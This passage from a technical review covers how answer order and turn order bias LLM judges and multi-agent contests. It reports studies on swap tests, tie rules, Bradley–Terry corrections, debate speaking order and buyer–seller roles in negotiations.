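| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.9% | 37% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.0% | 42% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36.7% | 39% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36.7% | 54% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.1% | 36% | 37% |

Seven of the eight judges chose the version shown second more often, although GPT-5.4's preference was small enough that it could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 still changed about a quarter of its verdicts, but the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so an organiser who looked only at how often each position won would have missed them.

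These figures do not show that judges have become worse since GPT-4, which changed 18% of its verdicts on MT-Bench. Ai and colleagues had judges compare two copies of an answer that differed only in where an advertisement sat. Such copies are much more alike than most pairs of answers in MT-Bench. The judges were also told not to write out a step-by-step analysis. None of the study's reliability checks repeats a comparison in the same order, so some reversals may be inconsistency unrelated to order.

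Inconsistency can't explain the most lopsided result of 2026. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked three judges to compare news summaries in both orders, using the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable. They then looked at the pairs whose verdict changed.

| Judge | Pairs whose verdict changed | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Tie in one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
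| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot in both orders for 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders for only one. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model much like the extended Bradley–Terry model, with one number for each judge's lean toward a slot. Their estimates imply that when two summaries are equally good and the judge does not call a tie, the first wins about 1% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5, 24% with GPT-4o-mini and 45% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They describe DeepSeek-V4-Flash as effectively unaffected by position because its estimate is compatible with zero. However, its raw counts suggest a mild lean, since a fair coin would produce a split as uneven as 68 to 38 only about 0.5% of the time.

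A newer or generally stronger model is not necessarily a more consistent judge. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) had models judge pairs of long creative texts in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the same slot both times in 62.0% of pairs, compared with 46.0% for GPT-5.2 and 10.6% for Kimi K2.6, so choosing DeepSeek-V4-Flash for its good result on summaries would be risky. On medical reviews, GPT-5.2 had the highest rate of the eight judge set-ups, at 55.6%.

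### When order matters most

The best-supported finding is that order changes the verdict more often when the two answers are close in quality. For example, if a judge scores each answer out of ten but adds half a point to the second, swapping the answers changes the winner only when their scores without the bonus differ by less than half a point.

When Wang and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 changed its verdict in 46.3% of the comparisons between Vicuna and ChatGPT, but in only 5.0% of those between Vicuna and Alpaca-13B, a much weaker model. Order often decided the result when GPT-4 scored the two answers within a point of each other, but its verdicts were fairly stable when the scores were three or more points apart.

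Shi and colleagues also found that position consistency rises with the gap in quality, but part of that relationship comes from how they measure the gap. They define it as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, and they count an inconsistent pair as half a win, so inconsistent verdicts pull the win rate towards 50% and make the two models look close. If a judge's position consistency is 0.6, for instance, the measured gap can't exceed 30 percentage points, however different the models are.

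An experiment can avoid this circularity by varying the difficulty directly. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with two possible answers. In the easiest version, the models also saw a passage that contained the correct answer. A harder version left out the passage, and the hardest replaced both options with answers unrelated to the question. Order had almost no effect in the easiest version, but its effect grew steeply as the questions became harder.

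The results in *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fit this pattern less well. Seven language models compared translations for faithfulness, fluency and style. On English-to-Chinese translations, about a third of the verdicts changed when the order was swapped. But pairs that had split the three human annotators were not consistently more sensitive to order than pairs on which all three agreed. One possible explanation is that people can disagree about two very different translations, for instance when one is more accurate and the other reads better. Disagreement among people would then be a poor measure of how close the translations seem to the judge. Whatever the explanation, an organiser can't find the order-sensitive pairs just by looking for those that divide people.

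Order changes more verdicts when two answers are close in quality, which is a particular problem for leaderboards because the models that are hardest to rank tend to produce similarly good answers. Averaging over easy and hard pairs makes a judge look more consistent than it is on closely ranked models. GPT-4's 5% rate of changed verdicts for Vicuna and Alpaca is weak evidence of how it would handle two leading models. A useful swap test therefore uses answers from the models that the leaderboard has to tell apart.

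Preference fairness can be used to estimate how much answer order could distort a comparison. Across both orders, the second slot wins a share of (1 + *PF*)/2, because consistent verdicts give each slot one win and inconsistent verdicts give both wins to the same slot. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's *PF* of 0.22 on DevBench, the second slot wins 61% of the time. If the answers of two equally good models always appeared in the same order, the second model would seem to lead by about 78 Elo points, far more than the gap between the leaders on Arena's table. Using both orders removes this false lead but, as the previous section showed, also shrinks real differences.

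Order also seems to matter more when the question is subjective. In the advertising test, the average swap error was 25% when judges were asked which advertisement is easier to notice, but 43% when they were asked which one they would be more likely to click. GPT-5.4 showed the sharpest contrast. When the advertisements carried a label, swapping their order changed 13% of its verdicts on overall preference and 52% of those on clicking, which is about the rate expected from random choice. Labruna and colleagues also report stronger effects for subjective tasks, such as picking the more persuasive of two replies from an online debate. In that task, however, the models did not see the post that the replies answered, so missing context may account for some of the effect.

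The evidence on length is weaker, and nobody has shown that length itself makes order matter more. Chen and colleagues used texts that averaged about 3,500 tokens for creative writing and 4,800 for medical reviews, and some judges were very sensitive to their order. But they did not compare these with short texts on the same tasks, and creative writing is subjective at any length. Shi and colleagues statistically analyzed several possible influences, including length, and found only a very weak link between length and the effect of order. Long texts may still be harder to judge for other reasons.

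The number of answers may matter too. When Shi and colleagues asked models to pick the best of three answers instead of two, GPT-4o's position consistency fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34. Some drop is inevitable, because the same answer now has to win in three orders instead of two.

### Causes inside the model

A language model processes the first and second answers differently. Most current models use causal attention, in which the processing of each word can draw on earlier words but not later ones, so the first answer can affect how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. Models also encode each word's position in the text, for example through numbers called positional embeddings. Shi and colleagues cite two research groups that removed position bias by altering these mechanisms. That is good evidence that the bias arises through them, but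 only people with access to a model's internals can use this method.

This built-in asymmetry doesn't explain why some judges favour the first answer and others the second. The direction varies even when there is only one answer to judge. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, asked models to choose one of five scores from a list and rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 28% of the time and Gemma 3 27B chose the last 31% of the time, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

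Training is the most likely source of the difference, since it can change a judge's lean while the model's design stays the same. Ai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on people's choices about the advertisements, showing it each pair in both orders. When the advertisements carried a label, the untrained model agreed with people in 78% of the cases where they preferred the second version, but in only 20% where they preferred the first. After training, the figures were 67% and 49%. The training also taught the model what people like, so not all of the change is due to a weaker lean. Still, the model's attention and positional embeddings did not make such a strong lean towards the second version unavoidable.

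A judge's apparent preference for a position may partly be a preference for its label. In most tests the first answer is always "A" or "Option 1", so swapping the answers changes both their positions and their labels. Labruna and colleagues describe earlier work on multiple-choice exams that attributed most of the inconsistency to labels, but their own test does not separate the two effects either. Separating them would require four versions of each comparison, with each answer appearing in each position under each label. An organiser who only wants a fair ranking does not need to do this, because showing both orders balances the labels as well as the positions.

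It is also unclear whether reasoning makes judges more consistent. Gao and colleagues found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were generally more consistent than the other judges of translations. But when Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with and without its reasoning mode, reasoning made it less consistent. The share of pairs in which it picked the same slot in both orders rose from 16.0% to 21.3% for creative writing and from 21.1% to 37.8% for medical reviews. The second study isolates the effect of reasoning better because it uses the same model both times, but it covers only one model.

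Asking the judge to ignore the order of the answers is not enough. Wang and colleagues told the judge not to let the order affect its judgment, but ChatGPT still changed 82.5% of its verdicts when it compared Vicuna's answers with its own and the order was swapped. Because they used this instruction throughout, testing whether it helps at all would require running the same comparisons without it. The next section covers corrections that do not depend on the judge following such an instruction.

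### Human judges

People who compare two texts side by side could also be influenced by their order. In the advertising test, the annotators (students and researchers) saw the two versions in random left–right order. They chose the left one in 50.8% of their clear verdicts when the advertisement had a label and in 50.9% when it didn't. Differences this small from 50% could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging overall preference on the same material, chose the first version only 35% to 37% of the time.

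An even split between left and right does not prove that people are consistent. Such a split corresponds to a preference fairness near zero, which GPT-5.4 also achieved while changing a quarter of its verdicts. To measure the position consistency of people, researchers would have to show the same person the same pair again in the opposite order. This is harder than with a model because a person may remember the first verdict.

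The result may not carry over to public voting. Ai and colleagues checked whether their annotators were paying attention and replaced the answers of those who failed. Visitors to a public arena are not checked this way, and Arena found that voters favoured the left answer in the battles it creates from ordinary chats.

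## Ways to correct for answer order

Since telling a judge to ignore answer order is not enough, organisers change how they collect or count its verdicts. They can show each pair once in a random order, show it in both orders and combine the results, or estimate the order effect and subtract it. Any of these methods can stop answer position from favouring one model. They differ mainly in how they treat pairs where the judge's verdict changes with the order.

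### Twenty prompts under different rules

Suppose X and Y answer 20 prompts. A judge scores both answers to each prompt out of ten, once with X's answer first and once with Y's first. X scores higher in both orders on nine prompts, and Y on five. On the other six, which model scores higher depends on the order.

| Prompt | X's lead when X is first | X's lead when Y is first | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
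| 15 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| 16 | −1 | +2 | +0.5 |
| 17 | −2 | +3 | +0.5 |
| 18 | −2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 19 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 20 | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |

On five of these six prompts, whichever answer comes second wins in both orders, so the judge favors the second position. The next table counts a tie as half a win. Its last column gives the 95% margin of error in percentage points, treating each prompt as one observation.

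| Rule | X wins | Y wins | Ties | X's win rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X always first | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% | ±22 |
| X always second | 14 | 6 | 0 | 70% | ±20 |
| One random order per prompt | 12 on average | 8 on average | 0 | 60% on average | ±21 |
| Both orders, scores averaged | 13 | 6 | 1 | 68% | ±20 |
| Both orders, disagreement is a tie | 9 | 5 | 6 | 60% | ±18 |
| Both orders, disagreements set aside | 9 | 5 | 0 (6 set aside) | 64% | ±25 |
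| Bradley–Terry model with a slot effect | – | – | – | 60% | ±18 |

Randomizing the answer order gives the right result on average, but X's win rate in a single run can be anywhere from 45% to 75%, depending on which order is drawn for each of the six order-sensitive prompts. In about one run in nine, X does not finish ahead.

That noise shrinks as the number of prompts grows, and a random order needs only one verdict per prompt. If judge calls are the main expense, 40 similar prompts shown once each would give a margin of ±15 points, narrower than the ±18 from 20 prompts shown twice. Showing each prompt in both orders is more useful when prompts are scarce, or when the organiser wants to know which verdicts depend on order.

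*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) judges each pair in both orders and picks a winner at random when the verdicts disagree. If the judge always names a winner, each answer has the same chance of winning as it would with a single random order, but the method needs twice as many judgements. It also gives the organiser a list of the pairs where the verdict changed with the order.

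Averaging the scores takes the size of each lead into account, so it picks a winner on five of the six reversed prompts, and X wins four of them. Counting the reversed prompts as ties ignores the size of the leads. Setting them aside raises X's win rate to 64%, because it removes prompts that X and Y split evenly, but it also widens the margin of error, because only 14 prompts remain.

The Bradley–Terry model averages X's log-odds of winning in each slot, which are 0 when X is first and 0.85 when X is second. The average, 0.42, is X's estimated lead and corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. Every margin in the table is wide enough to include 50%, so the 20 prompts don't establish that X is better under any of the rules.

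### Averaging scores and probabilities

Wang and colleagues, whose 2023 study showed that order could decide whether Vicuna beat ChatGPT, also proposed a correction called balanced position calibration. The judge scores each answer *k* times in each slot, and the answer with the higher average wins. For an answer *R* with scores *S* in the first slot and *S′* in the second, the average is

$$CS_R=\frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(S_R^{\,i}+S_R'^{\,i}\right)$$

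One study compared scoring in both orders with scoring in a single random order, using six sets of scores for each method. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 60.9% of questions when it used one order, and on 62.5% when it gave three sets of scores in each order. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. The test had only 80 questions, so these gains amount to one or two questions and are weak evidence that using both orders gives better verdicts. GPT-4's agreement was 52.7% before any changes, and most of its improvement came from explaining before scoring and from repeated scoring.

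Judges that do not give scores often still assign a probability to each verdict, and an organiser can combine these probabilities before choosing a winner. *TrustJudge* (2025) adds them across the two orders:

$$m[k]=p_1[k]+p_2[-k],\qquad k\in\{1,-1,0\}$$

Here 1 means the first answer shown wins, −1 means the second wins, and 0 means a tie. The second term has a minus sign because the answers are swapped. Suppose the judge gives X 45%, Y 50% and a tie 5% when X is shown first, and X 80%, Y 15% and a tie 5% when Y is shown first. The two verdicts disagree, but adding the percentages across both orders gives X 1.25 and Y 0.65, so X wins.

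The best evidence that disagreements between a judge's verdicts in the two answer orders contain useful information comes from Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with the better answer labelled, and gave half credit for a tie. Choosing the most likely verdict in each order and then combining the two verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7%. Combining the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict gave 73.1%. Both methods give the same verdict when the two orders agree, so the whole gain came from pairs on which the orders disagreed.

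A stronger judge has less room to improve. In a version of the test without a tie option, GPT-4o improved by less than one percentage point on RewardBench, from 89.7% to 90.5% when it gave no explanation and from 88.4% to 88.6% when it explained first.

In the test with Llama, forcing a winner by combining the probabilities first improved accuracy but raised the mean squared error from 0.240 to 0.265. This measure assigns an error of 0.25 to a tie, 0 to a correct winner and 1 to a wrong winner, so naming a winner reduces the expected error only if it is right more than 75% of the time, compared with a threshold of 50% for improving accuracy. Keeping the averaged probability as a graded result instead of turning it into a win gave a lower squared error of 0.222, with an accuracy of 73.2%.

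*IJev* (2026) found a similar difference when models chose from lists of options. Averaging over reorderings gave five models average accuracies 0 to 1.8 percentage points higher than an earlier correction that still left some dependence on order. The models' stated probabilities also matched how often they were right more closely in all 25 combinations of model and benchmark.

### Ties and pairs set aside

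Some organisers leave a comparison unresolved when the two answer orders produce different verdicts. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Lit2Test, a benchmark in which models read four research papers and propose an experiment that could prove a hypothesis wrong. Four models wrote proposals for 200 sets of papers, which made 1,200 pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each pair in both orders. The benchmark combines the two verdicts into one case, which is stable if the same proposal wins twice and order-sensitive if the winner changes or either verdict is a tie.

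The paper based its ranking on the 950 stable cases and reported the 250 order-sensitive cases separately. It argues that a reversed verdict means the judge cannot resolve the comparison, and that averaging would hide this. The Llama result suggests that excluding these cases is too strict, since reversed verdicts can still contain information about which answer is better. But reporting the reversed cases shows readers how much of the ranking depends on them.

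The gap between the two leading models depended heavily on how order-sensitive cases were counted. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 90 stable cases and lost in 38, and another 72 cases were order-sensitive. Excluding those 72 gives GPT-5.2 a 70% win rate and a lead of about 150 Elo points. Counting them as ties reduces its win rate to 63% and its lead to about 92 points. Excluding order-sensitive cases discards the most data when the models are closely matched. The judge was order-sensitive in 36% of the cases between these two models, but in only 8% of those between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the lowest-ranked model.

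Two further checks show how far the Lit2Test ranking can be trusted. Counting all 250 cases as ties left the order of the four models unchanged. When the researchers instead assigned every order-sensitive case in the most damaging way, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed above GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but the order within each pair could change. This worst case is easy to calculate and more informative than a count of reversals alone.

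Scoring a tie as half a win is a convenient approximation. *Extended Bradley-Terry models* (2010), a set of lecture slides, calls it crude and points to models from 1967 and 1970 that treat a tie as a separate outcome. The approximation seems to do little harm in practice. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on four sets of model verdicts and found that treating ties separately reduced prediction error by at most about 2%.

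A more serious problem is that a tie can mean either that the answers are equally good or that the judge can't see a real difference. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, separated these cases using pairs that people had also judged. Their ties came from instructions to ignore citations, not from swapping the order, but the same ambiguity applies. When two answers differed only slightly, at least one person called a tie on 96% of pairs, and the judges called ties about as often. On another 100 pairs, one answer usually left out a necessary step, and both annotators preferred the complete answer on 91. With a fairly strict instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still called a tie in 28.5% of its comparisons on these pairs. When the citations were removed beforehand, Sonnet and two other commercial judges picked the complete answer in 97% to 100% of comparisons,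 so those ties hid a difference the judges could detect.

Defenders of the tie rule reply that an uninformative tie is better than a false win. If the judge cannot tell two answers apart, a tie gives each model half a point, whereas judging them in one fixed order gives a full point to whichever answer is in the position the judge favours. Randomising the order makes these false wins cancel out on average but adds noise, which is why the margin in the example was ±21 points with one random order and ±18 with ties.

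The reply is right for pairs on which the judge has no information. It is weaker when the judge's probabilities still indicate which answer is better, because a tie discards that information. The reply also holds only if the organiser reports how many ties came from disagreement between the two orders. Otherwise, when a judge responds only to position, readers could mistake its row of 50% scores for evidence that the contestants are equally good.

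### Is the second order worth its cost?

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared showing the answers in random order with judging both orders and averaging the judge's probabilities. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, averaging reduced the share of prompts with non-transitive preferences (for example, A over B, B over C and C over A) by 17% to 44%. These figures do not measure reductions in position bias itself or in disagreement with people.

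With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, averaging made such preferences slightly more common. Order affected this judge on more than 96% of the prompts, and its averaged preferences were often close to 50%, where a little noise can decide which answer comes out ahead. Even for GPT-4-Turbo, some of the improvement may be due to extra data, because the averaged result used four judge calls per comparison, two in each order.

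Judging a pair again with the answers swapped may be unnecessary when the judge is confident. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested JEV on 27,367 pairs of statements from political science. JEV is a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text.

| Probability JEV gave its verdict | Pairs | Verdicts that reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 36.6% |
| 0.50–0.70 | 2,984 | 11.5% |
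| 0.70–0.85 | 2,881 | 1.4% |
| 0.85–0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% |
| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0.00% |

Swapping only the pairs below 0.70 would avoid 69% of the second calls and miss about 41 of roughly 2,400 reversals. This assumes the probability from a single order is as informative as the figures in the table. Other judges may be less well calibrated.

The organiser can also send uncertain pairs to a better judge. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran JEV in both orders and sent the uncertain pairs, 31% of 1,610, to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the fee. In 2023, Wang and colleagues sent the 20% of questions with the most divided verdicts to people. GPT-4's agreement with the human majority rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, but the same majority supplied the verdicts on the referred questions, so 16 of the 80 questions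 were automatically counted as correct.

### Estimating the order effect

An analyst can estimate the order effect along with the contestants' strengths instead of cancelling it. Davidson and Beaver's 1977 extension of the Bradley–Terry model does this by including *g*, the advantage of being first. The best-fitting strengths and *g* make the expected number of wins equal the actual number, both for each contestant and for the first slot overall. Standard software can fit the model, including the R package documented in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025).

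Some designs make it impossible to separate the order effect *g* from the models' strengths. If a benchmark always shows the baseline's answer first and the baseline wins 60% of the time, the baseline may be better, or it may only benefit from being shown first.

Cai and colleagues give the exact condition in *DIAL*. The comparisons must connect all contestants, and they must contain a suitable loop. To check a loop, go round it from contestant to contestant, adding 1 for each comparison in which the contestant being left was shown first and subtracting 1 if it was shown second. The order effect can be estimated if at least one loop has a total other than zero. The simplest is one pair in both orders, with a total of 2. But no pair has to appear twice. If A is shown before B, B before C, and C before A, the three log-odds are

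$$(\theta_A-\theta_B+g)+(\theta_B-\theta_C+g)+(\theta_C-\theta_A+g)=3g$$

The strengths cancel, so the average of the three log-odds is *g*.

DIAL estimates separate model strengths and an order effect for each judge. It then identifies preferences that the judges share and uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust them towards human preferences. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges in both orders, on three benchmarks with human votes. To test the correction, they took five order-sensitive judges and swapped the answers in only 5% of the comparisons. The pooled ranking, which ignored order, became much worse at predicting held-out human votes. Adding eight artificial judges that responded only to position made it worse still, and also harmed a version of DIAL without the order effect. The full versions of DIAL stayed stable.

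The experiment gives good reason to model order when the data are unbalanced, for example because someone else collected them. If an organiser can show every pair in both orders, the design already prevents answer position from favouring any language model. Modelling order still helps in that case, because averaging over the two orders shrinks real differences, which makes a biased judge seem less sensitive to quality than it is. Liu and colleagues calculate that a judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time appears only about 36% as sensitive to small differences in quality as it really is.

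This matters when an organiser combines several judges and gives less weight to those that seem insensitive. In 65,208 verdicts from four datasets, adding an order effect for each judge reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14% to 23%. On three of the datasets, it also changed which three judges looked least sensitive. On MT-Bench, it put GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1, which matched the ranking from human votes. The evidence for better rankings is weaker than the evidence for better predictions. Order partly determined the verdicts, so a model that includes order should predict them better, but the error in predicting human votes on MT-Bench fell by only about 1.5%.

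Adding terms to the model can also make a ranking worse. In a 2026 study of judges that prefer elaborate answers, Xu and colleagues simulated a judge with no bias. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model found 86% of the best answers, but a model that also estimated bias found 79%. The model also assumes that each judge's bias is the same for every pair. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) relaxes that assumption.

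### Two verdicts on the same pair

Judging 20 pairs in both orders produces 40 verdicts, but they are not independent, because both verdicts on a pair compare the same two answers. In the example, treating them as independent would shrink the margin of error from ±18 points to ±15. The mistake is larger when the judge is more consistent. If the judge never reversed itself and X won 12 of the 20 pairs, the second order would add no information about X's win rate. The correct margin would then be ±21, but assuming independence would still give ±15.

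Lit2Test therefore counts each pair once. Even pairs are not fully independent, because six of them share each set of papers. Resampling whole sets made the intervals 11% to 27% wider. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, 95% intervals contained the true value only 83% to 84% of the time when calculated as if verdicts on the same prompt were independent. Grouping the verdicts by prompt brought that rate within a percentage point of 95%.

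### Consistent but wrong

A judge can pick the same answer in both orders and still be wrong. Cai and colleagues use human comparisons because judges can differ from people even after DIAL removes the judges' order effects.

In Li and colleagues' results, the judge JEV reversed 95 of 1,850 verdicts when the answers were swapped, and it was at least 90% confident in only three of those. About 5% of all its judgments at that level of confidence, which included some on single answers, were wrong. Swapping the answers would therefore miss most of these high-confidence errors on pairs, because the judge would pick the same wrong answer again.

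## First moves and unequal sides in games, debates and negotiations

Corrections for answer order work because the two answers stay the same when the judge reads them in the opposite order. In a game, debate or negotiation, each move depends on the earlier ones, so changing who goes first can change everything that follows. Suppose a seller asks $80, the buyer offers $40 and they settle at $58. If the buyer speaks first instead, it might open at $30, the seller might reply with $65, and every later offer would respond to a different history. Reordering the old transcript would not show this new outcome, because replies would appear before the offers they answer, so the models have to negotiate again.

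The two sides also often have different jobs, such as selling and buying. A model can then do well because it moved first, had the easier job, or is the better model.

### Measuring the advantage of moving first

A model's first-mover advantage is the difference between its results when it moves first and its results when it moves second, against the same opponents:

$$F_i = P(i \text{ wins} \mid i \text{ moves first}) - P(i \text{ wins} \mid i \text{ moves second})$$

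Chess is the best-known example of a first-mover advantage. In games between strong human players, White has historically scored between 52% and 56%, counting a draw as half a win. If White scores 55%, two equal players would each score 55% with White and 45% with Black, a first-mover advantage of 10 percentage points. Playing White would then be worth about 35 Elo points. Some authors report only White's excess over 50%, which is half as large for equal players.

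Measuring a first-move advantage takes many games. If two closely matched models play 100 games without draws, 50 in each order, the difference between a model's win rates when moving first and second has a 95% margin of error of about 20 points. Reducing that margin to 10 points takes about 190 games in each order.

Moving first can also be a disadvantage. In two-player poker, the dealer acts last in every betting round after the first and so sees the opponent's decision before making its own.

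Many organisers balance the move order without reporting how much advantage it gave. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games*, tested 12 models in three games: a tower-defence game, a card battle and a turn-based duel. Every pair played in both move orders, and the models alternated between attack and defence. Pooling the results from both orders hides the size of the advantage, so an organiser who wants to measure it has to keep them separate.

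These games fall between an answer comparison and an ordinary match. Each model writes a complete strategy, and a simulator plays the two strategies against each other. The move order can affect the battle but not that round's strategies, which the models have already written. The models see the result after each round and may revise their strategies, so the order can influence what they write next.

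### Speaking first in a debate

The clearest measurement of how turn order affects language models comes from *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, September 2026). Teams of two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model discussed multiple-choice questions. The models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the team's answer. Each team debated every question twice under the same instructions, once with the stronger model speaking first and once with it speaking last. The experiment covered ten combinations of models and 798 questions from four exams.

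To measure influence, Xu and colleagues first asked each model the questions on its own. They then kept the questions on which the strong and weak models disagreed and the team's final answer matched one of theirs. The strong model's influence is the share of these questions on which the team gave the strong model's answer.

| Strong model's place | Added instructions | Strong model's influence | Correct team answers |
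|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| Last | None | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Last | Strong model less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Last | Strong model less agreeable, weak models more | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| Last | Strong model more agreeable | 47.8% | 61.3% |

Speaking first instead of last raised the strong model's influence by 21 percentage points. The team's accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, partly because order can't change much on questions where the models already agree. In either order, the team did better than the strong model alone, which answered 62.3% of the questions correctly.

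A likely reason is that only the first speaker answers the question independently. The others have already read at least one answer and its justification. When the strong model speaks last, it has read two answers from the same weaker model, and those answers often support each other.

The advantage of speaking first is a different effect from position bias in reading. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that rearranged viewpoints the models had written independently. Later viewpoints had more influence in that experiment, whereas turn order favoured the first speaker in the other. An organiser therefore can't use a judge's known preference for the first or second answer to predict who gains from speaking first.

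The effect on influence was larger when the models were closer in ability. The fitted trend implies an advantage of about 25 points when the models' solo accuracies are 10 points apart, and about 16 points when they differ by 35. On leaderboards, answer order also matters most between closely matched models. But the 21-point figure does not directly apply to a contest between two models, because the strong model here faced two opponents that could outvote it.

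The attempted remedy was to make the strong model less agreeable by instructing it to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to keep its answer unless it saw strong evidence against it. This recovered less than half of the influence that the strong model lost by speaking last, but about 70% of the lost accuracy. Making the weak models more agreeable as well further increased the strong model's influence but lowered accuracy, probably because the weak models then gave up some correct answers. Instructions about extraversion had no consistent effect on influence.

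The instruction may help a team whose only aim is a correct answer. It is a poor fix when the aim is to rank models, because the organiser would have to know in advance which model is stronger and then give the contestants different instructions. The organiser can avoid both problems by having each model speak first equally often.

First-speaker effects can also fade. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) staged debates between language models playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral character, and tried all six speaking orders. Order changed the average attitudes on three of the four topics. All three characters leaned further right at the start when the Republican opened and further left when the Democrat did. Most of the difference had disappeared by the closing remarks, after ten rounds.

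Longer debates do not reliably fix the problem, though. In the question-answering experiment, agreement within the teams had largely levelled off by the fourth round, so extra rounds would probably have changed little. The political characters also had assigned views to return to, whereas a model answering an exam question can adopt someone else's answer.

Speaking order in a debate can affect both the debaters and the judge. In *Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025), two teams argued over whether a news item was real or fake. GPT-4o played all the debaters and the five judges, who each divided seven points between the teams. Reversing which team spoke first changed 12 of 200 verdicts. In a separate test, renaming the teams from "Affirmative" and "Negative" to "Supporter" and "Skeptic" changed nine.

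The debaters' output was partly random, so some of these verdicts might have changed even in a rerun with the same order and names. Order itself therefore probably accounts for fewer than 12 changes in 200. Its effect may be larger in debates between equally good cases. In this test one team always defended a false claim, and speaking order is less likely to decide the winner when the evidence clearly favours one side.

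### Buyers and sellers

In a debate, the team that has to defend a false claim has the harder job, whichever team speaks first. In a negotiation, buyers and sellers also have different jobs, but the evidence is mixed on which is easier.

In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) ran 1,737 rounds of a negotiation game with six models. The item costs the seller 40 units of an invented currency, and the buyer will pay at most 60. The seller makes the first offer, and the models have ten turns to agree. The seller wins if the price is above 50, and the buyer wins if it is below 50. Buyers won 53.5% of the rounds, sellers won 41.0%, and the rest were draws.

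Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, using a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Its main measure is a model's share of the surplus, which is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. In the game with limits of 40 and 60, for example, a price of 55 gives the seller 75% of the surplus and the buyer 25%. Twelve of the 13 models took a larger share as sellers than as buyers. The median difference was 3.7 percentage points per deal, and the largest was 13.6, for Claude Opus 4.7. The exception, GPT-4o-mini, took a share 6.3 points larger as a buyer.

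The buyers' advantage in the first study came from two weak sellers.

| Model | Win rate as seller | Win rate as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 42% | 50% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 8% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5% | 42% |

Buyers won 88% of the rounds when GPT-4-Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Flash was selling, but only 36% when one of the other four models was selling, with sellers winning 59%. The overall figures thus reflect this group of models more than the game, and removing those two models as sellers would have reversed the conclusion about which role is better.

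The instructions also contributed to the gap between buyers and sellers. Jeon and colleagues assigned the models personalities, and sellers told to be altruistic or cooperative won only about 16% of their rounds, while buyers with the same personalities won 43%. The scoring rule made the gap look larger because it doesn't account for how far a price is from 50. The average agreed price was about 49, so buyers took only slightly more than half of the surplus.

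*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) had already reported a similar result in a similar game with the same limits of 40 and 60, where most pairs of models settled below 50. GPT-4 was the best buyer and paid 41 on average.

In TERMS-Bench, every model negotiates with the same simulated counterpart, a program whose decisions follow fixed rules with some randomness. Each model plays 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. In each role, it makes the first offer half the time. The seller advantage therefore can't come from sellers always making the first offer or from some models meeting weaker buyers.

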